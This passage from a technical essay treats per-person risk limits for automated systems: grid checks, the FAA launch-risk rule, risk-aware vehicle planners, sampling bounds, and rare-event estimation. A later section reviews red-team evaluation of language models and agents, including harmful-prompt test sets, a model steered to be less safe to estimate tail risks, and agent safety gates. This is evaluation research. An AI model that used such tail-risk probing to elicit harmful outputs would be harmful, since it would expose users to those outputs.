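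L is the fastest rate at which the risk can change with distance. If the town is a square 10 kilometers wide and the grid points are 100 meters apart, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, and nobody is more than 71 meters from the nearest one. If the risk changes by at most 0.002 in a million per meter, the margin is about 0.14 in a million, so the software can approve a route if the risk at every grid point is at most 0.86 in a million. Halving the spacing halves the margin but roughly quadruples the number of points. At a spacing of about 32 meters, there are as many points as residents.

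Even then, the grid has an advantage over a list of residents, because it also covers people who are only passing through. But it needs a reliable value for L. If L is only a guess, there could be a small area of high risk between the grid points, and the check would not guarantee that the people in it are below the limit. Risk can also jump at a wall, since a person indoors may have a very different chance of being hurt from a person a meter away outdoors. The usual solution is to calculate a separate grid for each type of shelter.

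### The United States launch rule

American law limits the risk that a rocket launch may pose to any one person, and operators use most of these shortcuts to check that limit. Part 450 of the federal aviation and space regulations (eCFR, *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*) allows a launch only if no member of the public has more than a one-in-a-million probability of becoming a casualty. It also sets a collective limit of 10⁻⁴ expected casualties. A casualty is someone who is killed or injured seriously enough to need hospital treatment. The limits cover debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects. They apply to each launch separately, so the yearly risk to someone who lives near a busy launch site can be much higher.

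The rule has looser limits for "neighboring operations personnel", people who do essential work for other operations at the launch site:

| Group | Individual limit | Collective limit | Most people who can be exactly at the individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, except people in aircraft | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |
| Neighboring operations personnel | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 |

The last column follows from the other two. If n members of the public each have a risk of 10⁻⁶, their expected casualties total n × 10⁻⁶. This can't exceed 10⁻⁴, so n is at most 100, and if it is 100, everybody else's risk must be zero. By the same argument, at most 1,000 people can have a risk of a tenth of the individual limit or more. The drone's per-person limit alone allows total expected casualties a thousand times higher than a rocket launch is allowed.

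The count of 100 leaves out people in aircraft because the collective limit excludes them. The operator must instead keep the probability that dangerous debris hits an aircraft to one in a million, so 300 people on one plane could all be at the individual limit at once.

The analysis begins with the probability that the rocket fails. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the operator must consider how earlier vehicles from developers in similar circumstances performed. Once the vehicle has flown twice, the operator considers its own record. The operator then divides the probability among the phases of flight and the ways the rocket could fail, such as an explosion or a wrong turn. This step leaves room for judgment, especially with new rockets, and every later number depends on it. The FAA asked for public comments on draft guidance about it, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability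 of Failure* (2025).

For each type of breakup, analysts next list the fragments and calculate a probability distribution of where they might land. The calculation accounts for uncertainty about the wind, the drag on each fragment and the speed at which the breakup throws it outward.

The third input is population data, which covers where people are at different times and how many are outdoors, in buildings, in vehicles or on ships. Operators do not always need this data in full detail. *New Practice for Population Modeling for Launch and Reentry Public Risk Analysis*, from the standards body ASTM, describes a planned standard with simplifying assumptions for operators who can show that a launch's risk is acceptable using a cruder model.

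Analysts then estimate what the debris would do to a representative person. Suppose the rocket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking up during a certain ten seconds of flight. The breakup would scatter 200 dangerous fragments evenly over 10 square kilometers, and each would injure anyone within an area of one square meter. If the breakup happened, a person standing in the debris field would have about a 200 / 10,000,000 chance of injury, or 20 in a million. Multiplying by the one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakup gives a risk of 0.02 in a million. The person's total risk is roughly the sum of these risks over all periods of flight and types of failure, so 50 periods like this one would bring it to the limit.

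The calculation doesn't depend on who the person is, so analysts can repeat it for a hypothetical person at each point of a grid and draw a contour around the places where the risk would exceed one in a million. They use separate grids for people on land, on ships and in aircraft. The operator has to survey, publicize, control or evacuate the area inside the contour as necessary to meet the limits. *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, Wilde's 2014 presentation about an older version of the rule, describes the test as being for the "riskiest location" and notes that the individual limit determines the minimum size of these areas. The operator can therefore meet the limit for every person without a list of names, partly by moving people out of places where their risk would exceed it.

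The FAA notes that the number of grid cells greatly affects computing time. It advises against cells so large that one contains more than 99% of the possible impact points of the debris that could fall there, and prefers less than 10%. Analysts enclose the contours in a simple polygon and commonly add a buffer zone. The guide does not tie the buffer's width to a maximum rate of change like L, so the buffer is sensible protection against errors between grid points but does not prove that there are none. The contours do help with the averaging problem, because they give the risk at each location and so can show the dangerous end of the village even when the village's average looks fine.

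Operators can run the analysis weeks or months before the launch, in an "availability study" that repeats it for the range of winds, populations and trajectories that might occur. With 20 wind patterns, five trajectories and four population patterns, that would require 400 analyses. If some combinations fail, the operator sets launch conditions that exclude them, and on the day only has to check that those conditions hold. Operators can instead run the analysis during the countdown, using the latest wind measurements and population data. This takes fewer runs and leaves less uncertainty, but the operator has only a few hours to finish. Either way, the risk must be within the limits at the moment of launch, not just on average over the launch window.

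Half a second is too short for the drone to run anything like a countdown analysis. But its software could prepare risk maps overnight for many combinations of route, wind and time of day, then look up the right one before take-off, so that only the work that depends on new information has to fit within the decision time. The guarantee then holds only for conditions that the maps cover, so if there is an unexpected street festival, the check should fail until the software has a map for it.

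In November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to Part 450 (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). All three concern a separate requirement to protect against accidents that could injure many people at once, and none changes the individual risk limit. One would let operators skip a casualty calculation for a vehicle that falls out of orbit naturally if they can show that it breaks up enough to make multiple casualties from one event unlikely. The FAA estimates that this would save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work. Comments are due by December 9. Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that a broader overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027.

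### A car that checks everyone it detects

There are far fewer people to check for a car than for a rocket, because in the next few seconds the car can only hit people who are nearby, so it is practical to check them one by one. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues makes a new plan at every time step. With 500 candidate trajectories and 12 detected road users, it would calculate 6,000 risk values for each plan.

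To get through them quickly, the planner uses a simple model of harm. A neural network predicts where each road user is likely to be, which gives a probability p of a collision at each moment. The planner then estimates how much the collision would change the speed of road user A:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two road users, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car traveling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who, with the bicycle, weighs 90 kilograms and is traveling at 20 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The planner converts this change into a harm value between 0 and 1:

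H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash data, and c_area depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues fit the formula separately for protected road users, such as people in cars, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. These are two groups in the earlier sense, except that the formula also accounts for differences in speed, mass and angle. H is based on the probability of an injury at level 3 or above on a standard medical scale, the same threshold the FAA uses to define a casualty. The planner's risk value is the highest p × H along the trajectory, so it is roughly the probability of a serious injury at the worst moment.

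A trajectory is valid only if it stays within a "maximum acceptable risk". It is less clear whose risk this limits. For this test, the planner combines the risks from several possible collisions only for the automated car itself:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…(1 − R_n)

Geisslinger and colleagues give "information asymmetry" as the reason, presumably because the car knows much less about the collisions other people might have with one another. A cyclist's risk value therefore covers a collision with the automated car, but not one with a truck that swerves to avoid the car. They also don't explicitly state that each other road user's risk must be below the threshold. In their example, a car has to stay behind some cyclists because overtaking would be too risky, which is consistent with a limit on either the cyclists' risk or the car's. If the threshold applies only to the car's combined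 risk, it doesn't limit the cyclists' risk, because a collision that badly injures a cyclist may barely affect the people in the car.

A companion paper, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), tries to estimate a value for the threshold by comparing automated cars with other forms of transport. In its simulations of 2,000 scenarios, lower thresholds reduced the risks. This is evidence that the threshold affects how the car drives, but not that every road user's risk stayed below it.

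When no trajectory is valid, the planner minimizes only its risk cost. This cost combines the average risk, the differences between people's risks, and the greatest harm anyone could suffer regardless of its probability, and it gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. Because the cost is not the highest individual risk, a trajectory can score well while one person's risk rises. The fallback therefore doesn't necessarily protect the person already furthest above the threshold.

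In the 2,000-scenario test, the ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for every group of road users compared with a "standard" planner that ignored risk. The simulated accidents gave less clear results, with similar total harm to other road users under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The lower risk values for pedestrians and cyclists are stronger evidence than the accident totals, but they are the planner's own estimates, so a mistake in the harm model would affect both the planning and the evaluation.

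The 2026 planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* also estimates how uncertain each other road user is about what the car will do. For example, if the car is in a driver's blind spot, that driver's risk is higher from their own perspective than from the car's. In 683 simulated scenarios, a version that balanced the car's perspective with everyone else's raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a version that considered only the car's perspective. A third version, which considered only the other road users' perspectives, had the worst overall results because it put so much risk on the car.

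This is a better account of who faces what risk, but it doesn't limit anyone's risk. The planner minimizes the average risk across road users, so with ten road users, it could accept a higher risk for one if the risks to the other nine fell enough. The per-person rule requires the software to calculate each person's risk and compare it with the threshold before averaging.

### Where the shortcuts fail

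The representative person's risk understates the risk to someone who is unusually easy to injure. The FAA acknowledges that the probability of injury depends on whether the person is male or female, an adult or a child, but its sample injury curves are for a "typical person". Suppose a frail resident is five times as likely as a typical one to be seriously injured by the same fragment. At a spot where the typical risk is 0.5 in a million, the frail resident's risk is 2.5 in a million, but nobody evacuates the spot because it lies outside the contour.

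A cruder calculation can protect this resident better. The simplest method the FAA accepts is to assume that any hazardous fragment that hits a person causes a casualty, so frailty makes no difference to the result. A more detailed model replaces this assumption with a realistic estimate for a typical person. This lets the operator launch in more situations, but it removes the safety margin that frail people had.

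Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, gender and other personal characteristics out of their harm model, as ethics committees recommend. This is reasonable, because few people want a car to decide whom to endanger by guessing their age. But an 85-year-old and a 25-year-old on the same crossing then get the same risk value, although the older one is more likely to be badly hurt. The car could instead treat every pedestrian as if they were as fragile as the 85-year-old. The limit would then hold for older people too, without the car guessing anyone's age, but the car would drive more slowly and refuse more maneuvers.

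People the sensors miss need a similar solution, because the planner checks only the road users on its list, and a child hidden behind a parked van isn't on it. A launch operator has less of this problem, because the contours show where a person would be in danger whether or not anyone is known to be there. A car's planner could likewise include a hypothetical child behind every parked van. The car would then have to drive very slowly on a street full of parked vans, though that may be appropriate.

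All of these repairs rely on physical distance, but some risks spread in other ways. Suppose an automated purchasing system for a chain of hospitals buys up most of a region's supply of an antibiotic. The people at risk are patients elsewhere who will need the drug next week, and they can't be identified from a map. A false health warning online can reach even further, since someone in another country might read it and stop taking their medicine. In both cases it is hard to draw a boundary and show that nobody outside it is affected, or to identify the most exposed person. In the antibiotic example, that person might be a patient who has a rare allergy to the alternative drug and whose pharmacy has run out of the antibiotic.

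A grid could cover people's traits instead of their locations, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of traits. With ten levels for each trait, two traits need 100 points and ten traits need ten billion, more than the number of people alive. Even with yes-or-no traits, 17 traits give 131,072 combinations, so checking each of the 100,000 residents in the drone example would take less time. Checking a random sample of people avoids this growth, but it can miss the one patient with the allergy. For a given grid spacing, the margin must also grow with the number of traits. If each trait runs from 0 to 1 and the spacing between grid points is h, the farthest someone can be from a grid point is h√d / 2, where d is the number of traits. Going from two traits to 50 makes that distance five times as large, so keeping the same margin requires one-fifth the spacing for every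 trait.

The growth is avoidable if each trait affects the risk in a known direction. If risk always rises with frailty, time spent outdoors and the weakness of the roof, the software can combine the worst value of each and check a single hypothetical person, however many traits there are. For the drone, this might be a very frail person who spends all day outdoors under the lowest part of the route. If that person's risk is within the limit, so is everyone else's. If it exceeds the limit, the check doesn't show whether any real resident's risk does too, because there may be no resident with all of those traits.

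## Estimating risk by sampling

The software can estimate probabilities from random samples instead of calculating them exactly. It can simulate possible futures, such as millions of flights along one route, and count how often each resident is harmed. Or it can choose residents at random and check only those. The two methods use similar mathematics but give different guarantees. Simulating futures checks every resident, with a small chance that the verdict is wrong. Sampling residents leaves most of them unchecked, so the result describes the town as a whole rather than any particular resident.

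### How many flights to simulate

Suppose Anna's risk from a route is above the limit p. Each simulated flight then leaves her unharmed with a probability below 1 − p. If the flights are independent, the probability that she has a clean record, meaning no simulated harm in n flights, is below (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). To keep this below a chosen error probability α, the software needs

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

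At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million simulated flights. The same formula works for other limits. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies in simulated environments, gives about 45 clean episodes for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives about three billion clean runs for a limit of one in a billion at 95% confidence.

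The number of simulated flights needed does not depend on how complicated the world is. With the 60 yes-or-no facts that made an exact check take 37 years, three million simulated flights require 180 million random draws, one per fact per flight. A computer can make these draws in under a second.

One simulated flight also tests the risk to every resident, because the software can record whoever the drone hits. If the software approves a route only when nobody is harmed in three million simulated flights, the confidence level is 95% for the whole town. When a route breaks the limit, at least one resident's risk is too high, and the software can approve the route only if that resident happens to be unharmed in every simulated flight.

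Individual records are less reliable. If every resident's risk were just above the limit, about 5,000 of the 100,000 would still have clean records after three million flights. This matters if the software uses clean records to decide who needs no further checking. The probability that at least one person above the limit has a clean record is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most N × e^(−pn). Keeping it below α requires

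n ≥ ln(N/α) / p

For the town, this is about 14.5 million flights per route. The number grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a town twice the size would need about 700,000 more flights per route, and a population of eight billion would need about 26 million per route. Simulating 14.5 million flights at a microsecond each takes 14.5 seconds. To simulate all 50 routes in half a second, the drone would need about 1,450 processors, and more to allow for the extra errors that come from testing many routes.

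All of these numbers assume independent flights. Suppose the software saves time by reusing 1,000 random wind patterns for all 14.5 million flights. A dangerous wind that blows one day in 5,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from the 1,000 patterns. If the drone has a 1% chance of hitting Anna in that wind, her risk is at least two in a million. But if the wind is absent from the patterns, the simulation misses the risk it poses, however many flights the software adds.

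### Telling safe routes from unsafe ones

A rule that tolerates no simulated harm rejects almost every realistic route, because it in effect replaces the per-person limit with a very strict limit on harm to anyone. Suppose every resident's true risk is one in ten million, a tenth of the limit. In 14.5 million simulated flights, each resident is harmed about 1.45 times on average and has only a 23% chance of never being harmed. About 77,000 residents are harmed at least once. If each accident hits one person, the software is practically certain to reject the route, although everyone's true risk is well within the limit.

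The software can avoid this by allowing each person a few simulated harms before flagging them, but it must then simulate more flights. Let μ = np be the average number of simulated harms for a resident exactly at the limit, so that a resident at a tenth of the limit averages μ/10. The software flags anyone with more than xμ simulated harms, where x is between 0.1 and 1.

A Chernoff bound limits both kinds of error. If X is a resident's number of harms, then X ≤ c exactly when e^(−tX) ≥ e^(−tc), for any positive t. The probability of this is at most the average of e^(−tX) divided by e^(−tc). Choosing the t that makes this ratio smallest, and repeating the argument with e^(tX) for the other error, gives:

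probability of clearing a resident at the limit ≤ e^(−μ(1 − x + x ln x))

probability of flagging a resident at a tenth of the limit ≤ e^(−μ(0.1 − x + x ln 10x))

The two bounds are equal when x = 0.9/ln 10, or about 0.39, and both are then e^(−0.242μ). Multiplying by N to cover the whole town, and keeping the result below α, gives

n ≥ ln(N/α) / (0.242p)

This is about 60 million flights, four times as many as before. The software flags anyone with 24 or more simulated harms. The number rises quickly as the risk gets closer to the limit:

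| Risk that the software must tell apart from the limit | Simulated flights per route |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the limit | 60 million |
| Half the limit | 340 million |
| 90% of the limit | 11 billion |

If the risk is exactly at the limit, no number of simulated flights is enough to determine whether it exceeds the limit. An exact check has to settle even cases in which the risk differs from the limit by one combination out of 2⁶⁰. Sampling is fast only because it leaves such cases undecided, so it does not contradict the hardness results for exact checks. A designer has to choose how wide this undecided range may be. A wider range requires fewer simulated flights but causes more false refusals.

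### Stopping early

A fixed number of flights wastes computation when the answer is clear early on. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories, keeps a running score and stops as soon as the score is decisive. To test whether Anna's risk is p/10 or p, the software follows these steps:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each flight that leaves Anna unharmed, add ln((1 − p/10)/(1 − p)), which is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶.
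3. After each flight that harms her, subtract about 2.3, which is ln 10.
4. Clear her if the score reaches ln(1/α), and flag her if it falls to −ln(1/β), where β is the acceptable probability of flagging her wrongly. Otherwise, simulate another flight.

If α and β are both 5%, the score has to reach 3 or −3. If no simulated flight harms her, Anna passes after 3.3 million flights, and each simulated harm adds 2.6 million. If her risk is p/10, the test takes about four million flights on average. A test with a fixed number of flights and the same error rates needs at least 6.3 million.

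It is hardly possible to do better. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, give a lower bound on the average number of runs for any test that approves an unsafe system with probability at most α and a safe one with probability at least 1 − β:

average number of runs ≥ kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, p)

Here q is the true risk and p is the limit. The function kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easily one can tell the probabilities a and b apart. For Anna, the bound is 3.96 million flights.

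Testing the whole town reduces the saving. To keep the probability of any error among 100,000 residents small, the score has to reach about 14.5 or −14.5. A resident whose risk is a tenth of the limit typically passes after about 22 million flights, but the software must wait for the slowest of the 100,000 tests. The test is especially slow for a risk of 0.39 in a million, because additions to the score and subtractions from it cancel out on average. It then takes about 100 million flights, compared with 60 million for the fixed design. If time runs out before the test finishes, the software has to reject a route that is within the limit.

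### Making accidents more common

Plain sampling spends nearly all its time simulating uneventful flights, but sometimes the software can prove that most flights are harmless and skip them. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a method for computer programs in which a proof covers all inputs except a region of probability w. Sampling only that region reduces the number of runs by a factor of 1/w. Suppose the drone can hurt someone only after a motor failure or a loss of navigation, and one of these happens on one flight in 1,000. If the software simulates only those flights, it needs about 14,500 simulations instead of 14.5 million. This works only if the proof is correct for every flight it excludes.

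Importance sampling needs no such proof. The software simulates flights from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which accidents are more common. It corrects for the change by giving each flight a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate of Anna's risk is the total weight of the flights that harm her, divided by the number of simulated flights.

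For example, suppose the motor fails on one flight in 100,000, and the drone then hits Anna one time in 20. Her risk is 0.5 in a million. If the proposal makes the motor fail half the time, then 1,000 flights contain about 500 motor failures and 25 hits. Each flight that hits her has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.00002 / 1,000, again 0.5 in a million. Plain sampling would take about 50 million flights to produce 25 hits.

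Suppose the drone also has a two-in-a-million chance of losing navigation and flying straight into Anna's house. Her true risk is about 2.5 in a million, but if the proposal never includes a loss of navigation, the estimate stays at 0.5 in a million no matter how many flights the software simulates. The results also look reassuringly stable, because none of the simulated flights includes this accident.

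The usual remedy is to draw some flights, say 10%, from the original distribution, so that every possible accident can occur. The estimate is then right on average. But a loss of navigation would appear in only about one in five million simulated flights, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly not include one. If it did, that flight would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to 1%, 10,000 times the limit.

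Splitting estimates the probability of a rare accident in stages. The software scores how close a simulated flight is to harming Anna and divides the score into levels. It starts 1,000 flights, records the fraction that reach the first level, discards the rest, and copies those that reached it until there are 1,000 again. The copies continue with new random events. After repeating this for every level, the software multiplies the fractions to estimate the probability of harm. If one flight in ten gets from each level to the next, six levels give an estimate of one in a million, using about 6,000 partial flights.

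The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of score. If the score measures how far the drone has sunk, the method works well for a motor failure followed by a slow descent. But the drone might instead drop its parcel on Anna from its normal height. Such a flight has a low score until the last moment, so the software has probably discarded it by then, which makes the estimate too low.

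The bound from plain sampling holds whatever the accident looks like, as long as the world model includes it. Importance sampling and splitting can give much better estimates from the same number of flights, but only if someone already has a fairly good idea of how people get hurt. Without a separate argument that no important accident has been missed, these methods do not give a known confidence that everyone is within the limit.

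### Choosing people at random

Suppose the software can check any resident exactly in one millisecond but doesn't have time to check all 100,000. It picks n of them at random. If more than a fraction f of the town exceeds the limit, the probability that all n pass is below (1 − f)ⁿ. So if 2,995 randomly chosen residents all pass, this shows with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the town exceeds the limit. Checking them takes about 3 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for the whole town.

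The result supports the statement that at most 0.1% of residents exceed the limit, but the per-person limit requires that nobody does. In a town of 100,000, up to 100 people could still exceed it, and the check does not bound how high their risk is.

Route B from the first section passes low over one house, whose occupant has a 1% chance of dying. A sample of 2,995 residents includes the occupant only 3% of the time, so the check approves the route 97% of the time. To include any particular person with 95% probability, the software would have to sample 95% of the town, which saves almost no computation.

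Choosing a new sample before each flight helps a little. The software would eventually pick the occupant and reject Route B, but this would take about 33 flights on average, and the occupant would face a 1% risk of death on each flight before then. If the software used the same sample for every flight, it might never pick the occupant.

Sampling only the people at risk works better. If all the risk from a route falls on the 5,000 people in the strip from the previous section, the software can choose all 2,995 people in its sample from that strip. If four or more people in the strip exceeded the limit, the sample would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. So if everyone in the sample passes, we can be 95% confident that at most three people exceed the limit. That is far fewer than 100, but the check would not protect them.

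The residents in the sample should also be chosen independently. Picking a few streets and checking ten people on each is convenient, but neighbors have similar risks, so the tenth person adds less information than the first. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction to AI tests, dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten people per street and a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 2,995 gives about as much information as 1,576 people chosen independently. The correction is approximate, but it gives a reasonable estimate of the information lost.

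### Rare behavior in language models

Tests of language models usually combine both kinds of sampling. The prompts in a test are a sample of what users might ask, like a sample of residents. The model's responses are also random, so each response is like one simulated flight.

Kaur uses the zero-harm formula to work out what common safety tests can establish. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful responses is below 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of a perfect result. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or 299,572 if the true rate is one in 100,000. The largest of the eight test sets in the comparison has 2,100. These bounds apply only to prompts from the same distribution as the test, and extending them to another distribution requires an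 assumption that connects the two.

Whether a test counts prompts or responses also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. For four of the prompts, at least one response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. This is a fairly good estimate of the fraction of such prompts, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

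Checking only one response to each prompt can miss many harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

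To estimate such probabilities with fewer responses, they used importance sampling. They drew responses from a proposal, a version of the same model that they made less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They mixed in the original model so that the proposal could produce every response the original could. This method gave estimates that matched those from brute-force sampling and used 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

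This is good evidence for probabilities of around one in 10,000 and above. It is weaker for lower probabilities, because the comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 responses contained no harm. Some estimates are far too low to check this way. For one question about making people feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but rewording the question raised it to 0.0015. Even a correct estimate for one user's wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from another user's wording.

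Much smaller probabilities can be checked in small models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied three models, with one, two and four layers, using eight distributions of random input text. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produced with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

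Importance sampling did best. Another method also did better than naive sampling. It split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

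Their scores also included a correction fitted using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this correction. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the activations, with a score that measures how close the model is to producing the target token. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their errors varied more from token to token.

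The best method depended on how heavily the comparison penalized estimates that were too low. With a per-person limit, an estimate that is too low can lead to approving a dangerous action, while one that is too high leads to refusing a safe one. The recombination method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error, but its estimate for a particular token or person can still be too low.

The person at greatest risk is often the one who matters. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the equivalent for prompts, the risk from the worst prompt. They measure the probability q that each prompt in a small test produces harmful output, and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. In their model, −ln q for the worst prompt falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For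 example, if −ln q is 10 for 100 prompts and 8 for 1,000, the prediction is 6.4 for 10,000 and 5.1 for 100,000. The worst prompt's probability then rises from 0.005% with 100 prompts to 0.6% with 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, 34% of the forecasts were too low. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but a factor of ten is a large error when checking risk against a limit. They also depend on the worst cases continuing the trend of the others and on future prompts resembling the test prompts. A forecast for Route B based on a sample of residents who all have no risk would not reveal the one occupant with a 1% risk.

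### Agents that act in many steps

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to test because a single run can take a long time. Testers can save runs by starting the agent partway through a task, much as splitting does. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such tests show about a dangerous task with several milestones. If there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each, its probability of passing all four is at most about 6 in 100,000, at 97.5% confidence. Establishing this by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 failed runs instead of 40 short ones.

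The result for a longer campaign depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the 40 tests imply that its probability of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress, they imply this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the testers' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this assumption. If one hidden condition made the agent succeed at every milestone, multiplying the separate probabilities would greatly understate the risk.

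Zhao and colleagues test a related shortcut in an experiment. An organization wants to change an agent's safety gate, which can refuse commands that look risky. It has a log of 7,200 runs in which the gate let everything through. A proposed gate would refuse some commands and let the agent try again, but the log does not record what the agent would do after a refusal. Harm means a command that breaks the test environment's policy, and the organization will accept a gate only if the probability of harm is at most 0.25. For one proposed gate, the log alone placed that probability between 0.100 and 0.451.

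They then restored saved copies of the environment from just before each refusal and ran only what came afterwards. This gave an estimate of 0.158, close to the 0.165 in live runs, and their decision rule approved the gate. For a second gate, the estimate was 0.279 and the live result was 0.288, so the rule rejected it.

Their lower bound helps explain why this takes fewer runs than live testing. For the gate they approved, the log left about 35% of runs undecided, and about 17% of these ended in harm. The gate would reach the 0.25 ceiling only if about 43% of the undecided runs ended in harm. With error rates of 5%, telling 17% from 43% takes at least 17 reruns on average, while telling 15.8% from 25% in live tests takes at least 106. These minimums assume that the proportions in the log are exact and that the copies of the environment are perfect. If the copying could change the rate of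 harm in the undecided runs by 26 percentage points, no number of reruns would be enough.

Testers may also fail to anticipate a type of harm. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent's next session will contain a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. I. J. Good's classic estimate of this probability is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If five types have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.05%. The paper's method gives an upper bound that remains valid even if testers check the bound after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, this method gave tighter bounds than methods based on Good's estimate.

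The bound covers all new types of failure together, so it does not show who would be harmed by them. Like the zero-harm formula, it requires millions of sessions to certify a probability of one in a million. For the drone, these sessions would have to be real flights, because a simulator produces only the kinds of accident that its world model allows.

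## Bounding the risk from above

The software can approve a route without knowing each resident's exact risk. For Anna, it calculates a number u that is certain to be at least as high as her risk, and compares u with the limit p. If u is at most p, so is her risk. A check that approves a route only when this holds for every resident is sound, and unlike sampling, it cannot approve an unsafe route by chance. However, it can refuse routes that respect the limit. If Anna's risk is 0.4 in a million and the bound is 1.2 in a million, the software rejects the route even though her risk is within the limit. But if the bound is never more than three times the true risk, the software approves every route on which nobody's risk exceeds a third of the limit.

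Bounds are often loose because they treat related facts as unrelated. Suppose that in a north wind, the outward leg of a route gives Anna a risk of 0.8 in a million and the return leg 0.1 in a million, and that a south wind swaps these numbers. Her total risk is 0.9 in a million in either wind. Adding the worst value for each leg gives 1.6 in a million, as if both winds blew at once, so the software rejects the route. But this bound needs only one sum per resident, while an exact check needed 1,024 in the earlier example with ten weather conditions.

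### Counting expected harms

An exact check may have to record who has already come to harm, and this record can double the number of states with each additional person. The software can do without it by limiting the expected number of injuries to each person. Let K be the number of times the drone injures Anna during a flight. Then:

P(K ≥ 1) = P(K = 1) + P(K = 2) + P(K = 3) + …

E(K) = P(K = 1) + 2 × P(K = 2) + 3 × P(K = 3) + …

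The second sum is never smaller than the first. So if Anna's expected number of injuries is at most p, her probability of injury is also at most p.

If the world model lists its states, the software can find a policy that keeps these expected numbers within the limit by solving a linear program. This is a problem of maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns when the constraints are also weighted sums. Here, each unknown x(s, a) is the expected number of times the drone takes action a in state s. For Anna and Ben, the program is:

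Maximize: the sum over all s and a of r(s, a) × x(s, a)

Subject to:

1. for every state s in which the flight continues, the sum over a of x(s, a) = start(s) + the sum over all s′ and a′ of t(s′, a′, s) × x(s′, a′)
2. the sum over all s and a of c_Anna(s, a) × x(s, a) ≤ p
3. the sum over all s and a of c_Ben(s, a) × x(s, a) ≤ p
4. x(s, a) ≥ 0 for all s and a

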